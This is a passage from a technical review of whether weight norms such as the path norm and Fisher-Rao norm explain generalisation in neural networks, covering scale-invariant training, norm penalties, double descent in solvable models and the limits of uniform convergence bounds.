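Normalisation layers bring the values that a layer computes to a standard scale. If we multiply all the weights into a normalised layer by 10, the next layer still receives the same values. Rescaling ReLU units requires shrinking the outgoing weights to compensate, but here those weights can stay as they are, so the path norm rises tenfold while the function stays the same. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying all the trained weights θ by any positive c leaves the function unchanged. The gradient at cθ is 1/c times the gradient at θ, because a step of the same size is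 1/c times as large relative to the weights.

Consider ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ. Each step shrinks the weights by a factor ρ = 1 − ηλ and subtracts η times the gradient of the loss:

$$\theta_t=\rho\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

A second run starts from the same weights but has no weight decay, and its learning rate at step t is η/ρ^(2t−1), which grows exponentially. Suppose that before step t its weights are 1/ρ^(t−1) times those of the first run. Its gradient is then ρ^(t−1) times the first run's gradient, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a step of η∇L(θ_{t−1})/ρ^t. The new weights are

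$$\tilde\theta_t=\frac{\theta_{t-1}}{\rho^{\,t-1}}-\frac{\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1})}{\rho^{\,t}}=\frac{\theta_t}{\rho^{\,t}}$$

The two runs therefore compute the same function at every step, although their weights grow further apart. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the second run's weights are 148 times as large as the first's after 100,000 steps. If the network has two trained layers and a fixed output layer, its path norm is about 22,000 times as large. Zhang and Louis prove a general version that includes momentum and lets the weight decay vary over time.

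They then varied the growth rate in a fully connected network with normalised hidden layers and fixed output weights, trained on MNIST. The path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed near 10 per cent.

This is conclusive for norms of the raw weights in normalised networks. But the path norm is easy to repair for batch normalisation, a common type that multiplies each unit's value by a fixed number at test time. If we merge that number into the weights before calculating the norm, the merged weights are the same in both runs. The standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, so some of its large swings may come from weight scales that have no effect on the function. The experiments do not show how much variation would remain after merging.

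Zhang and Louis did not test the Fisher-Rao norm, but its definition implies that it would be the same under both schedules. Scaling the weights of a scale-invariant network leaves the loss on every example unchanged, so θ·∇ℓ is always zero. The Fisher-Rao norm over the trained weights is therefore zero in both runs, and in every other scale-invariant network, whatever its accuracy. The formula that uses only the outputs and the loss also gives both runs the same value, because they compute the same function. That value would still drift after interpolation, since under cross-entropy it tends to zero on the training data as the margins grow.

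### A bound on functions instead of weights

For contrast, Zhang and Louis use a bound that does not involve the trained weights. Suppose we set all the weights of a network at random and check whether it happens to label every training example correctly. Let P be the probability that it does, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. For two classes, a function drawn at random from those that fit the data has a test error ε that satisfies

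$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\;<\;\frac{\ln\frac1P+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and 1 − γ over the draw of the function. (Here γ is a probability, not a margin.)

A function with test error ε labels n fresh examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability that a random network has test error of at least ε and still fits the data is at most about (1 − ε)ⁿ. A random network fits the data with some total probability P. Networks with test error of at least ε can therefore be a large share of those that fit only if (1 − ε)ⁿ is not much smaller than P, which means that −ln(1 − ε) is at most about ln(1/P)/n. The remaining terms make this precise.

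If random networks labelled every input by a coin flip, P would be 2⁻ⁿ and the bound would be about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. For ResNet-50 on the original MNIST images, the bound was 10.1 per cent, which corresponds to a P of roughly e^(−1,050). This is vastly larger than the coin-flip value of 2^(−10,000), or e^(−6,931), so the architecture is strongly biased towards functions that suit the data. With scrambled pixels, the bound rose to 50.4 per cent.

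The bound also rose smoothly with label noise, ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty, and reflected how fast test error falls with more data on each. The PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise for all weights had nearly the same values on the three data sets. Zhang and Louis also found a weakness in bounds based on a network's compressed size, the alternative to norms described in the first section. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the complexity term in those bounds hardly changed with the amount of data, and most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error.

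However, the marginal-likelihood bound is stable partly because it ignores many details of the network and its training. To estimate P, Zhang and Louis replace the network with its infinite-width limit, in which the outputs of random networks follow a Gaussian distribution. The bound is then the same for any optimiser, learning rate or finite width. It cannot reflect feature learning or explain why a wider network has a lower test error than a narrower one. Strictly, it also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, rather than to the one that training finds.

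### Is sensitivity to the optimiser a fault?

Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function the network learns, but they reply that a measure should not change when the predictions and the test error stay essentially the same. The equivalent schedules fully support this reply. The ResNet-50 results support it less directly, because the functions differ. On the original MNIST images, the networks trained with Adam had lower norms and lower test errors than those trained with SGD, so the norm may contain some information about the optimiser. But the norm differed by a factor of more than 10,000 for a difference in error of about one point. The reversals under label noise are stronger evidence against the norm, because it ranks those networks in the wrong order even when the optimiser and the learning rate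 stay fixed.

Another objection is that better measures already correct for the scale of the weights, and Zhang and Louis's own scores partly support it. Scaling the noise to the weights reduces the typical variation of their PAC-Bayes measure from a factor of 1.7 to 1.1. A related measure, sharpness relative to weight size, did best in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Much of the instability therefore comes from using raw weight sizes and is avoidable. However, dividing the path norm by the margin barely helped, and Zhang and Louis reply that even the improved versions change qualitatively after small changes in training.

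They concede more to the objection that a bound for infinitely wide networks is a poor standard for finite ones. They use the bound only for calibration, and agree that one of the most important open questions is how finite networks outperform their infinite-width limits. This concession is decisive for comparisons between widths, because the bound doesn't cover them.

### Taking steps that respect the path norm

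The earliest attempt to use the path norm in training was an optimiser. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, start from the fact that ordinary gradient descent is not invariant to rescaling. If we rescale a hidden unit by 10, its incoming weights grow tenfold but their gradient becomes a tenth as large. A step then changes those weights 100 times less relative to their size. Path-SGD corrects this by dividing the gradient for each weight w by

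$$\sum_{\text{routes through }w}\;\;\prod_{\text{other weights on route}}(\text{weight})^2$$

In the small network from the first section, the only route through the first weight into hidden unit 1 continues through the outgoing weight 3, so the divisor is 9. After the rescaling, the outgoing weight is 0.3 and the divisor is 0.09. The gradient is a tenth as large and the divisor is a hundredth as large, so the step is ten times as large, like the weight itself. The network therefore learns the same function from either starting point. One extra forward and backward pass per batch, on a single input, calculates all the divisors.

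Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with ordinary SGD and AdaGrad, another adaptive method, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. Without dropout, Path-SGD often trained faster, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, but SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, Path-SGD generalised better than both, and it converged much faster on every data set except MNIST. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) extended Path-SGD to recurrent networks, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports lower test errors for those networks too.

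These results do not show that a smaller path norm lowers test error. Path-SGD limits how far each step moves the products along the routes, but it adds no penalty on the norm. The 2015 experiments report loss and errors but not the path norms of the trained networks, so we don't know whether Path-SGD reduced those norms. The gain could also come from better-scaled steps. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) shows that Path-SGD and batch normalisation are special cases of the same framework, so they may help for similar reasons.

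### Penalising the norm

An explicit penalty reduces the norm, but the effect on test error varies. In *Learning the mapping $\mathbf{x}\mapsto \sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2$* (2020), networks learn to sum the squares of their d inputs. A path-norm penalty reduced both the path norm and the test loss, and the norm no longer grew with d. But penalties on the absolute or squared weights also gave much sparser networks, so the benefit may not be specific to path norms.

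On real images, a strong enough penalty on the norm makes test error much worse. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 600 hidden units to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They used unusually small initial weights so that the path-1 guarantee would not be vacuous at the start. Without a penalty, it became vacuous during the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. Penalties strong enough to prevent this left the training error at about 20 or 30 per cent and the test error similarly high, compared with a test error of about 2 per cent for an ordinary network of this size. Even then, the guarantee was no better than the 50 per cent error of guessing.

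Zheng and colleagues used milder penalties in two 34-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one of them a ResNet. They penalised the products of the independent routes that define their basis-path norm, and also tried an optimiser that works directly with those routes. These are the average test errors over five runs:

| Training method | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 7.76% | 7.13% |
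| SGD with weight decay | 6.34% | 5.71% |
| SGD with basis-path penalty | 5.99% | 5.62% |
| Route-based optimiser | 7.00% | 6.66% |
| Route-based optimiser with basis-path penalty | 5.73% | 5.36% |

The penalty clearly improves on plain SGD, but for the ResNet its advantage over weight decay is only 0.09 percentage points, or nine of the 10,000 test images. The small difference is not surprising, because the penalty is weight decay with a different strength for each weight it covers. Zheng and colleagues left the skeleton weights unpenalised to save computation. Each other weight w lies on one independent route, with product sw, where s is the product of the skeleton weights on that route. Penalising the square of sw shrinks w at a rate proportional to s²w, so the strength of the decay depends on s². The route-based optimiser also lowered test error without any penalty.

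They did not vary the width of the image networks. In a test on film recommendations, they tried four network sizes, and the basis-path penalty gave better recommendations than the other penalties at every size.

### Fisher-Rao penalties in adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly after an attacker has slightly altered them, but it usually raises the error on unaltered images. Yin and Ruan try to limit this increase with a penalty that they derive from the Fisher-Rao norm. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest gain in accuracy on unaltered images was 0.92 percentage points, from 80.61 to 81.53 per cent. With a million generated training images, the largest gain was 2.42 points, but it came with a fall in accuracy under the strongest attack, from 54.61 to 52.41 per cent.

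Yin and Ruan's penalty is derived from an upper bound on the Fisher-Rao norm, but it does not keep the norm small. The bound is the average gap between the score of the correct class and the most distant other score. Yin and Ruan compare this gap for correctly and incorrectly classified images. After several approximations, they penalise the variance of the probabilities given to the wrong classes, calculated separately for the two groups. In the first epoch (one pass through the data), the penalty pushes the difference between the groups in one direction. It is then switched off until the last 10 to 25 epochs, when it pushes the difference in the opposite direction.

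They chose this schedule because the relative difference between the two gaps correlated positively with the extra loss from adversarial training after 10 epochs and negatively after 1,000. They measured these correlations in networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 5,000 units, but tested the penalty on standard architectures of fixed width. Because the penalty changes sign during training, these tests cannot show that a lower Fisher-Rao norm reduces test error.

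In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) report gains of up to 1 per cent on both unaltered and attacked images. They penalise the Fisher-Rao distance between a network's predictions for an image and for its altered version, not the Fisher-Rao norm of its weights. That distance can be zero however large the norm is, so this result isn't evidence about the norm either.

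### Why a penalty cannot isolate the norm

A norm can affect test error only by changing which function the network learns. A penalty on the norm changes that function in several ways at once, because it alters the gradient at every step, which affects the speed of training, the margins and the point at which training stops. The comparison network is also regularised, even without a penalty. Wide networks trained this way already generalise well, so ordinary training must favour some solutions over others. A penalty may strengthen that bias, weaken it or replace it.

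In a scale-invariant network, weight decay with a fixed learning rate produces the same functions as no weight decay with an exponentially growing learning rate. If weight decay lowers test error in such a network, the smaller weights cannot be the reason, because the second run achieves the same error with much larger ones. The relevant quantity is the size of each step relative to the weights. Relative step size may also explain part of the benefit of weight decay in the ResNet of Zheng and colleagues, since standard ResNets normalise most of their layers.

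A better experiment would reduce the path norm to the same value by several methods and check whether test error falls by the same amount each time. Researchers would also have to repeat it over a large range of widths to see whether the advantage of wider networks disappears when the norm is held equal. Gonon and colleagues ask a related question, still open, about whether networks can fit random labels under a constraint on the path norm. A constraint that prevented this but left accuracy on true labels intact would be much stronger evidence for the path norm as a capacity measure than a small reduction in test error.

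## What do exactly solvable wide models say about norm and test error?

Experiments on real networks rarely isolate the effect of the norm, but in some simple models mathematicians can calculate both the norm and the test error at every width. The main one is random-feature regression, a two-layer network whose first layer is frozen:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}a_j\,\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)$$

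The weights w_j into the h hidden units keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights a_j. This makes training an ordinary linear regression on h fixed features. When h exceeds the number of training examples n, infinitely many sets of output weights fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that gradient descent finds this solution without a penalty if it starts from a = 0. Every step adds a linear combination of the n training feature vectors, and the interpolator with the smallest norm is the only one that is such a combination.

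If every w_j has length 1, the length of a equals √h times the path-2 norm from the earlier sections. The √h is the width factor that the path-2 norm's guarantee requires.

### More features, smaller norm

To explain double descent, Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 MNIST images with random features made of waves instead of ReLUs. When there were as many features as images, the norm peaked and the classifier was useless. With more features, the norm and the test error both fell, and the infinite-width limit did better than any finite number of features.

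Their explanation is that a limited set of random features may not be able to produce the smoothest function that fits the data, but a larger set can approximate it more closely. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm, including the width factor, fell from about 695 with 40 random ReLU features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested whether the second descent depends on choosing a solution with a small norm. They fitted 3,000 MNIST images using random ReLU features and a very weak penalty that pulled the weights towards a chosen point. When that point was zero, test error fell again past the interpolation threshold. When they moved it far enough from zero, the second descent disappeared, although the solutions fitted the training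 data equally well. Lower test error therefore depends on which interpolating solution training selects as well as on the number of features.

### A linear model in which the norm falls and the risk rises

In the simplest solvable case there is no hidden layer. The inputs have independent coordinates with variance 1, and each label is b·x plus noise of variance s, where the true coefficient vector b has length 1. Let g be the number of coefficients divided by the number of training examples. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free label on fresh inputs, so always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. For g > 1, Hastie and colleagues proved that in large problems the minimum-norm interpolator has

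$$\text{excess risk}=1-\frac1g+\frac{s}{g-1}\qquad\qquad\text{squared norm}=\frac1g+\frac{s}{g-1}$$

With s = 0.25, the values are:

| g | Signal missed, 1 − 1/g | Noise fitted, s/(g − 1) | Excess risk | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

As g increases from 1.2 to 2, the norm and the risk both fall, which is what the small-norm explanation predicts. When g increases further to 4, the squared norm falls by more than half, but the risk rises.

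The cause is shrinkage. The fitted coefficients lie in the space spanned by the n training inputs. Without noise, they are the projection of b onto that space, which keeps a share 1/g of its squared length. Noise adds the same amount, s/(g − 1), to the squared norm and to the risk. Adding coefficients therefore lowers the norm both by reducing the noise in the fit, which lowers the risk, and by reducing the signal it captures, which raises the risk. The norm doesn't show which effect is larger.

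As g grows, the risk approaches 1, which is the risk of always predicting zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this limit to warn that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. The reversal occurs whenever s is less than 1. When s is larger, meaning there is more noise, the risk keeps falling towards 1.

Other measures reverse too. The usual guarantee for linear functions multiplies the norm by the typical length of an input and divides by √n. Its square equals g times the squared norm and falls from 1.50 at g = 2 to 1.33 at g = 4. Under the absolute loss, the Fisher-Rao norm on fresh inputs is the root-mean-square output, which here equals the norm of the coefficients and falls from 0.87 to 0.58 over the same range. On the training inputs it is 1.12 at every g > 1, because the outputs equal the labels.

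With an optimally tuned penalty on the squared norm, the excess risk equals 1 minus the squared norm, so a lower norm always goes with a higher risk. As g rises from 1.2 to 2 to 4, the squared norm falls from 0.54 to 0.36 to 0.19 and the excess risk rises from 0.46 to 0.64 to 0.81. These risks are all lower than those of the minimum-norm interpolator, so bad training does not explain why norm and risk move in opposite directions.

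### The starting point matters more than the size

The linear model also explains the experiment of Sa-Couto and colleagues. Gradient descent that starts from some vector other than zero ends at the interpolator closest to that vector. For g = 4 and s = 0.25, three starting points give:

| Starting point | Squared norm | Squared distance from start | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true coefficients b | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
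| Zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| A vector of length 1 at right angles to b | 1.08 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

The first and last solutions have the same norm, but one has 19 times the risk of the other. A small norm helps in this model only because zero is a better guess at b than a random vector.

The distance from initialisation orders all three correctly. If D is the squared distance between the starting point and b, the squared distance moved in training is D/g + s/(g − 1), and the risk is D(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1). Both rise with D when g is fixed. When g varies and the starting point stays at zero, the distance equals the norm, so it fails in the same way.

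### When extra width does help

In the linear model, g does not correspond exactly to width. Widening a network leaves the task unchanged, but adding coefficients to the linear model also adds input coordinates and spreads the same signal over more of them.

In one variant studied by Hastie and colleagues, each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, so every additional feature carries more information about them. The risk can then fall throughout g > 1 and reach its minimum as g tends to infinity. However, nonlinear features alone do not remove the reversal. Hastie and colleagues obtained the same risk formula as for the linear model when the features were the outputs of a frozen layer with a purely nonlinear activation and the labels were generated from those outputs.

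Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, calculated risk directly as a function of norm. In large random problems, the norm and the risk both stay close to fixed values that depend on the data distribution, the number of examples and the number of features. They derived equations for the norm, combined them with known equations for the risk, and eliminated the number of features.

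For random features with h > n, the result is a straight line. Its slope is positive and does not depend on the width. Suppose the task has m hidden coordinates of equal variance, where m is greater than n, and each feature is a random mixture of them. Then

$$\text{excess risk}=\frac{m-n}{n}\,\|a\|^2+\frac{2n-m}{m-n}\,s$$

With m = 2n, the risk equals the squared norm. For s = 0.25 and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the formulas give 1.5 for both at h = 2n, 1.0 at h = 4n and 0.83 at h = 10n, approaching 0.75 as h grows. That limit is the risk of the linear model at g = 2, because infinitely many random mixtures contain the same information as the 2n coordinates. Widening the frozen network therefore brings it closer to a fixed regression problem, whereas raising g in the linear model makes the problem harder.

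This is the best result so far for a norm across widths. In this model, the path-2 norm with its width factor ranks all interpolating networks correctly by test error, and the relationship is exact in the limit. But its slope and constant depend on the task and on n, so the norm cannot be used to compare networks trained on different data sets or on training sets of different sizes. With a penalty, the direction of the relationship can also change. Wang and colleagues found one combination of width and penalty strength at which the risk falls as the norm rises. There, most of the risk comes from signal that the network misses.

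### Equal norms, unequal risks

Wang and colleagues conclude that double descent does not exist when test error is plotted against norm instead of parameter count. For random features, networks with h < n trace a U-shaped curve, and those with h > n trace a straight line. In the second descent, test error falls along that line as the width grows and the norm shrinks.

The curve is still not a single function of the norm. A network with too few features to interpolate can have the same norm as a much wider one but a different risk. Wang and colleagues state as a general finding that the wider network then consistently has the lower risk, but their evidence is for random features. They derived the result for tasks whose hidden coordinates have variances that fall as a power law, comparing the two branches near h = n, and their simulations with 100 training examples agree.

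It also holds in the example with m = 2n. At h = 10n, the squared norm and the risk are both 0.83. A network with h = 0.62n has the same squared norm but a risk of 2.2.

The linear model contradicts it. For g < 1, least squares has an excess risk equal to the squared norm minus 1. For g > 1, Wang and colleagues give

$$\text{excess risk}=\sqrt{\big(\|\hat b\|^2-1+s\big)^2+4s}\;-\;s$$

where b̂ is the fitted coefficient vector. The square root is always larger than ‖b̂‖² − 1 + s, so this risk is always larger than ‖b̂‖² − 1. At equal norm, the model with more coefficients than examples is therefore always worse. With s = 0.25 and a squared norm of 1.25, for example, the risk is 0.25 at g = 0.5 and 0.87 at g = 1.45. The advantage of the wider model is a property of random features on a fixed task, and the norm alone does not imply it.

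### Counting effective parameters instead

Another way to remove double descent is to count only the parameters that affect predictions. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) shows that minimum-norm fitting is equivalent to two steps. The first reduces the features to n combinations without using the labels, and the second fits n coefficients to those combinations. Past h = n, additional features improve the combinations without adding fitted coefficients.

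In random-feature regression on MNIST, Curth and colleagues varied the number of features separately from the number of feature combinations they fitted. Fitting more combinations produced the classical U-shaped curve in test error, while adding features for a fixed number of combinations only lowered the error. They could move the peak in test error, remove it or create several peaks by changing when they switched from adding combinations to adding features, so the peak is not tied to interpolation itself.

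Each model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them compare all these models on one axis. They define the effective number of parameters as n times the average, over test inputs, of the sum of the squared weights. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples, each weight is 1/k, so the number is n/k. If it were computed on the training inputs instead, it would be n for every interpolating model, because the prediction for each training example is its own label. On test inputs, the effective number of parameters fell as they added features past the threshold, and the test error plotted against it was U-shaped.

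In the linear model, the effective number is n/s times the part of the risk that comes from noise. This is n/(g − 1) for g > 1 and ng/(1 − g) for g < 1. It equals n at both g = 2 and g = 0.5, although the risk is 0.75 at g = 2 and 0.25 at g = 0.5. Wang and colleagues object that the effective number does not depend on the true function, so it cannot reflect how much of the signal a model misses. The norm does contain some information about the signal, but it is mixed with the noise.

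### The norm also depends on the amount of data

If we keep the number of coefficients fixed and double the data, g falls from 4 to 2, and the squared norm rises from 0.33 to 0.75 even though the risk falls. *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) shows that which norms grow in this way depends on the solution that training selects.

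They consider the interpolator with the smallest ℓ_p norm, the p-th root of the sum of the absolute coefficients to the power p, for p between 1 and 2. A p near 1 favours solutions with few large coefficients, and p = 2 is the case above. They then measure the same solution with a different norm, ℓ_r, where r is between 1 and p. Once n is large enough for the true signal to dominate, the result depends on whether r exceeds 2(p − 1):

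$$\|\hat b\|_r\;\propto\;\begin{cases}n^{\frac1r-\frac{1}{2(p-1)}} & r\le 2(p-1)\\[2pt] \text{constant} & r>2(p-1)\end{cases}$$

For p = 1.75, the threshold is 1.5. The ℓ_1.75 norm levels off, but the ℓ_1 norm of the same solution grows as the cube root of n. A guarantee proportional to the ℓ_1 norm divided by √n would shrink only as n^(−1/6), so halving it would take 64 times as much data.

With fewer examples, the many irrelevant coefficients dominate. If the true function uses a single input coordinate and the number of coordinates is fixed, each of these norms grows roughly as √n, which cancels the division by √n. In experiments with 50,000 coefficients, the change between the two regimes came at about 1,400 examples for p = 1.5, but was outside the tested range for p = 1.9. The change also comes at larger n when the true function uses more coordinates.

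Zhang and Louis extended this to diagonal linear networks, in which each input's coefficient is the product of its own chain of weights. Gradient descent on these networks behaves like minimum-ℓ_p fitting, with p depending on the scale of the initial weights. In their experiments, the norms followed the predicted pattern. The initial scale can therefore determine whether a given norm levels off or keeps growing with more data, even with the same architecture. Nobody knows which p, if any, applies to deep networks.

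### Networks that learn features

Any general rule that a lower norm means a lower test error has to hold in these simple models, so the norm's failures in the linear case count against it. The norm's successes are harder to extend to other networks because, as Hastie and colleagues point out, their results apply to networks only when the weights hardly move during training, as in the kernel limit. They add that learning the features could change the results significantly.

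For example, the path-2 norm combined with its width factor fell together with the risk in the frozen network, where the output weights start at zero. The same combination did not explain the fall in test error in the fully trained MNIST networks of Neyshabur and colleagues. Under the standard recipe, the random initial weights alone make this combination grow as √h, a contribution that is absent in minimum-norm fitting.

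The evidence that trained networks follow the same double-descent curve is also weaker than it looks. In the two-layer experiments of Belkin and colleagues, each network below the interpolation threshold started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while those above it started from scratch. Sa-Couto and colleagues repeated the procedure on 4,200 MNIST images, and when they changed the width at which the reuse of weights stopped, the second descent moved with it. When they never stopped reusing weights, the wide networks did badly. This shows that the sharp change at the threshold came from the training procedure, but it does not affect the experiments in which every network started from scratch and test error still fell with width.

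Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves bounds for deep networks that do learn features, provided that training minimises the squared error plus a path-norm penalty. The penalty is the path-1 norm, except that it measures the weights into each first-layer unit by their Euclidean length. For a true function f* with a finite norm of the corresponding kind, and equal width h in every hidden layer, the mean squared error on fresh inputs is at most of order

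$$\frac{\|f^*\|^2}{h}+\big(\sigma^2+\|f^*\|^2\big)\,\min\!\left(r_n,\;\frac{W\ln n}{n}\right)$$

where σ² is the noise variance and W the number of weights, and the constants depend on the depth and the number of inputs. The first term is the error of approximating f* with h units per layer. In the second, r_n is √(ln n/n) for one hidden layer and (ln n/n)^(1/3) for more. In narrow networks this term grows with the number of weights, but in wide ones it stops at r_n, where the width no longer matters. The bound then falls towards a plateau as h increases. For deeper networks, halving the plateau takes about eight times as much data.

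Yu also proves lower bounds, which show that the error itself falls, rises and falls again if the penalty follows the theorem's schedule. The rise comes from the penalty rather than from overfitting. Below the threshold, the schedule strengthens the penalty in proportion to the number of weights, which shrinks the network's function too far towards zero, much as the minimum-norm solution loses signal in the linear model. Past the threshold, the penalty is much weaker, dropping from order 1 to order 0.03 with 10,000 examples and one hidden layer, ignoring constant factors.

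The peak therefore comes from seeking the faster bound. Yu shows that no single penalty strength can both meet that bound's conditions for narrow networks near the threshold and reach the plateau for wide ones. But the slower bound, which uses a weaker penalty, holds for the error on the training inputs at every width and has no peak. With that penalty alone, the theory gives no reason to expect test error to rise with width. Yu does not claim this for networks trained without a penalty, for which the question remains open.

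## Could any capacity measure succeed, and what would it have to use?

Most of the guarantees described so far come from uniform convergence, a proof method that bounds the gap for every function in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that when such a guarantee is vacuous, the problem may be the proof method rather than the choice of norm.

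They trained networks with five layers of weights and 1,024 units per hidden layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They updated the weights after every image and stopped when 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images. But the distance from initialisation again grew with the training set, at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two well-known bounds that contain these quantities grew as n^0.68, even though both divide by √n. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts test error to 30 per cent of its earlier value and makes the bounds 6.6 times as large.

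Measuring distance from a different fixed point would not help. Two networks that started from the same weights but trained on different images ended up further apart as n grew, so no fixed point stays close to all the solutions training might find. The bounds grew more slowly with n when batches were larger, so the growth depends partly on how the networks are trained.

### A problem that defeats every norm

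Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear problem in which uniform convergence fails whatever norm we choose. Each input consists of a signal x₁ and noise x₂. The signal has only a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n, so its squared length is close to 32.

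The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs multiplied by their labels:

$$w_1=2nu\qquad\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

The signal adds 4 to the margin of every example, because w₁·x₁ = 4y. The effect of the noise depends on the example. For a fresh input, w₂·x₂ is a sum of n inner products between unrelated noise vectors, which nearly cancel. For a training input, one of these terms is the squared length of its own noise. If we reverse the sign of that noise and keep the label, the term becomes negative. With D = 1,000n, the margins are:

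| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total, give or take 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets only about 4 in 100,000 fresh examples wrong, but it gets every example wrong in S′, a copy of its training set S with all the noise reversed. Reversing Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, so S′ was as likely as S to be the training set.

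This makes any uniform convergence bound nearly vacuous, even under the most favourable conditions. Suppose the class contains only functions that training produces, all with test error below a small ε, and we ignore a fraction δ of possible data sets. For every function learned from a remaining data set, the bound must be at least the difference between the function's test error and its error on any remaining data set. We ignore S with probability at most δ, and likewise S′, so if δ is at most 1/4, there must be an S for which we keep both. The function learned from that S has a test error below ε and an error of 1 on S′, so the bound is at least 1 − ε.

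The usual norm bound has the same problem. The weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so dividing their product by √n and by the training margin of 36 gives 0.94 at every n, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that a more detailed description of w₂ would not help, and it also applies to measures that give each function its own bound.

The argument depends on bounding the gap in both directions. The learned function does much worse on S′ than on fresh data, whereas a guarantee only has to exclude functions that do much better on their training data than on fresh data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that a truly one-sided bound could avoid this problem, but existing proofs are two-sided. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, have the same weakness. They also do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with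 weight decay.

Ordinary networks can behave in the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as 1/√n. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that gradient descent finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training points.

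### Bounding a simpler function nearby

If the irregularities hardly affect test error, a proof can treat them separately. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained function f with a surrogate g, which may fit the training data less well but belongs to a class that uniform convergence can handle. The expected gap of f is the expected value of

$$\big[\text{test}(f)-\text{test}(g)\big]+\big[\text{test}(g)-\text{train}(g)\big]+\big[\text{train}(g)-\text{train}(f)\big]$$

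Uniform convergence bounds the middle term, but the other terms need different arguments. In the linear problem, g can be the classifier with w₂ set to zero. It makes no errors and has only a few weights, so its gap is easy to bound. The remaining step is to show that f and g rarely disagree on fresh inputs, which requires directly calculating how the noise cancels.

Negrea and colleagues applied the method to a similar problem in which each input is a string of bits. The learned function is right everywhere except on the opposites of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped, so its test error is negligible. To build the surrogate, they replace the first k bits of each training input with random bits and average the resulting functions, which reduces the error on these opposites to about 2^(−k). For 1,000 inputs of 100 bits each, replacing 20 bits bounds the original function's gap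 at 1.4 per cent.

For linear regression with noisy labels, their surrogate is the minimum-norm function that fits the labels without the noise. Uniform convergence can then be one step in a proof, but the surrogate does not provide a capacity measure, because computing it requires the noise-free labels, which nobody has.

### Counting only the functions that fit

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that the surrogate argument does not show that a low norm is the reason for good generalisation. They keep the norm, but bound the test loss only for functions that fit the training data exactly. This removes the counterexample above, because the function learned from S gets every example in S′ wrong and so is not in the class when S′ is the training set.

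For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they proved that every interpolator with norm at most B has a test loss of at most about

$$\frac{B^2\;\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n}$$

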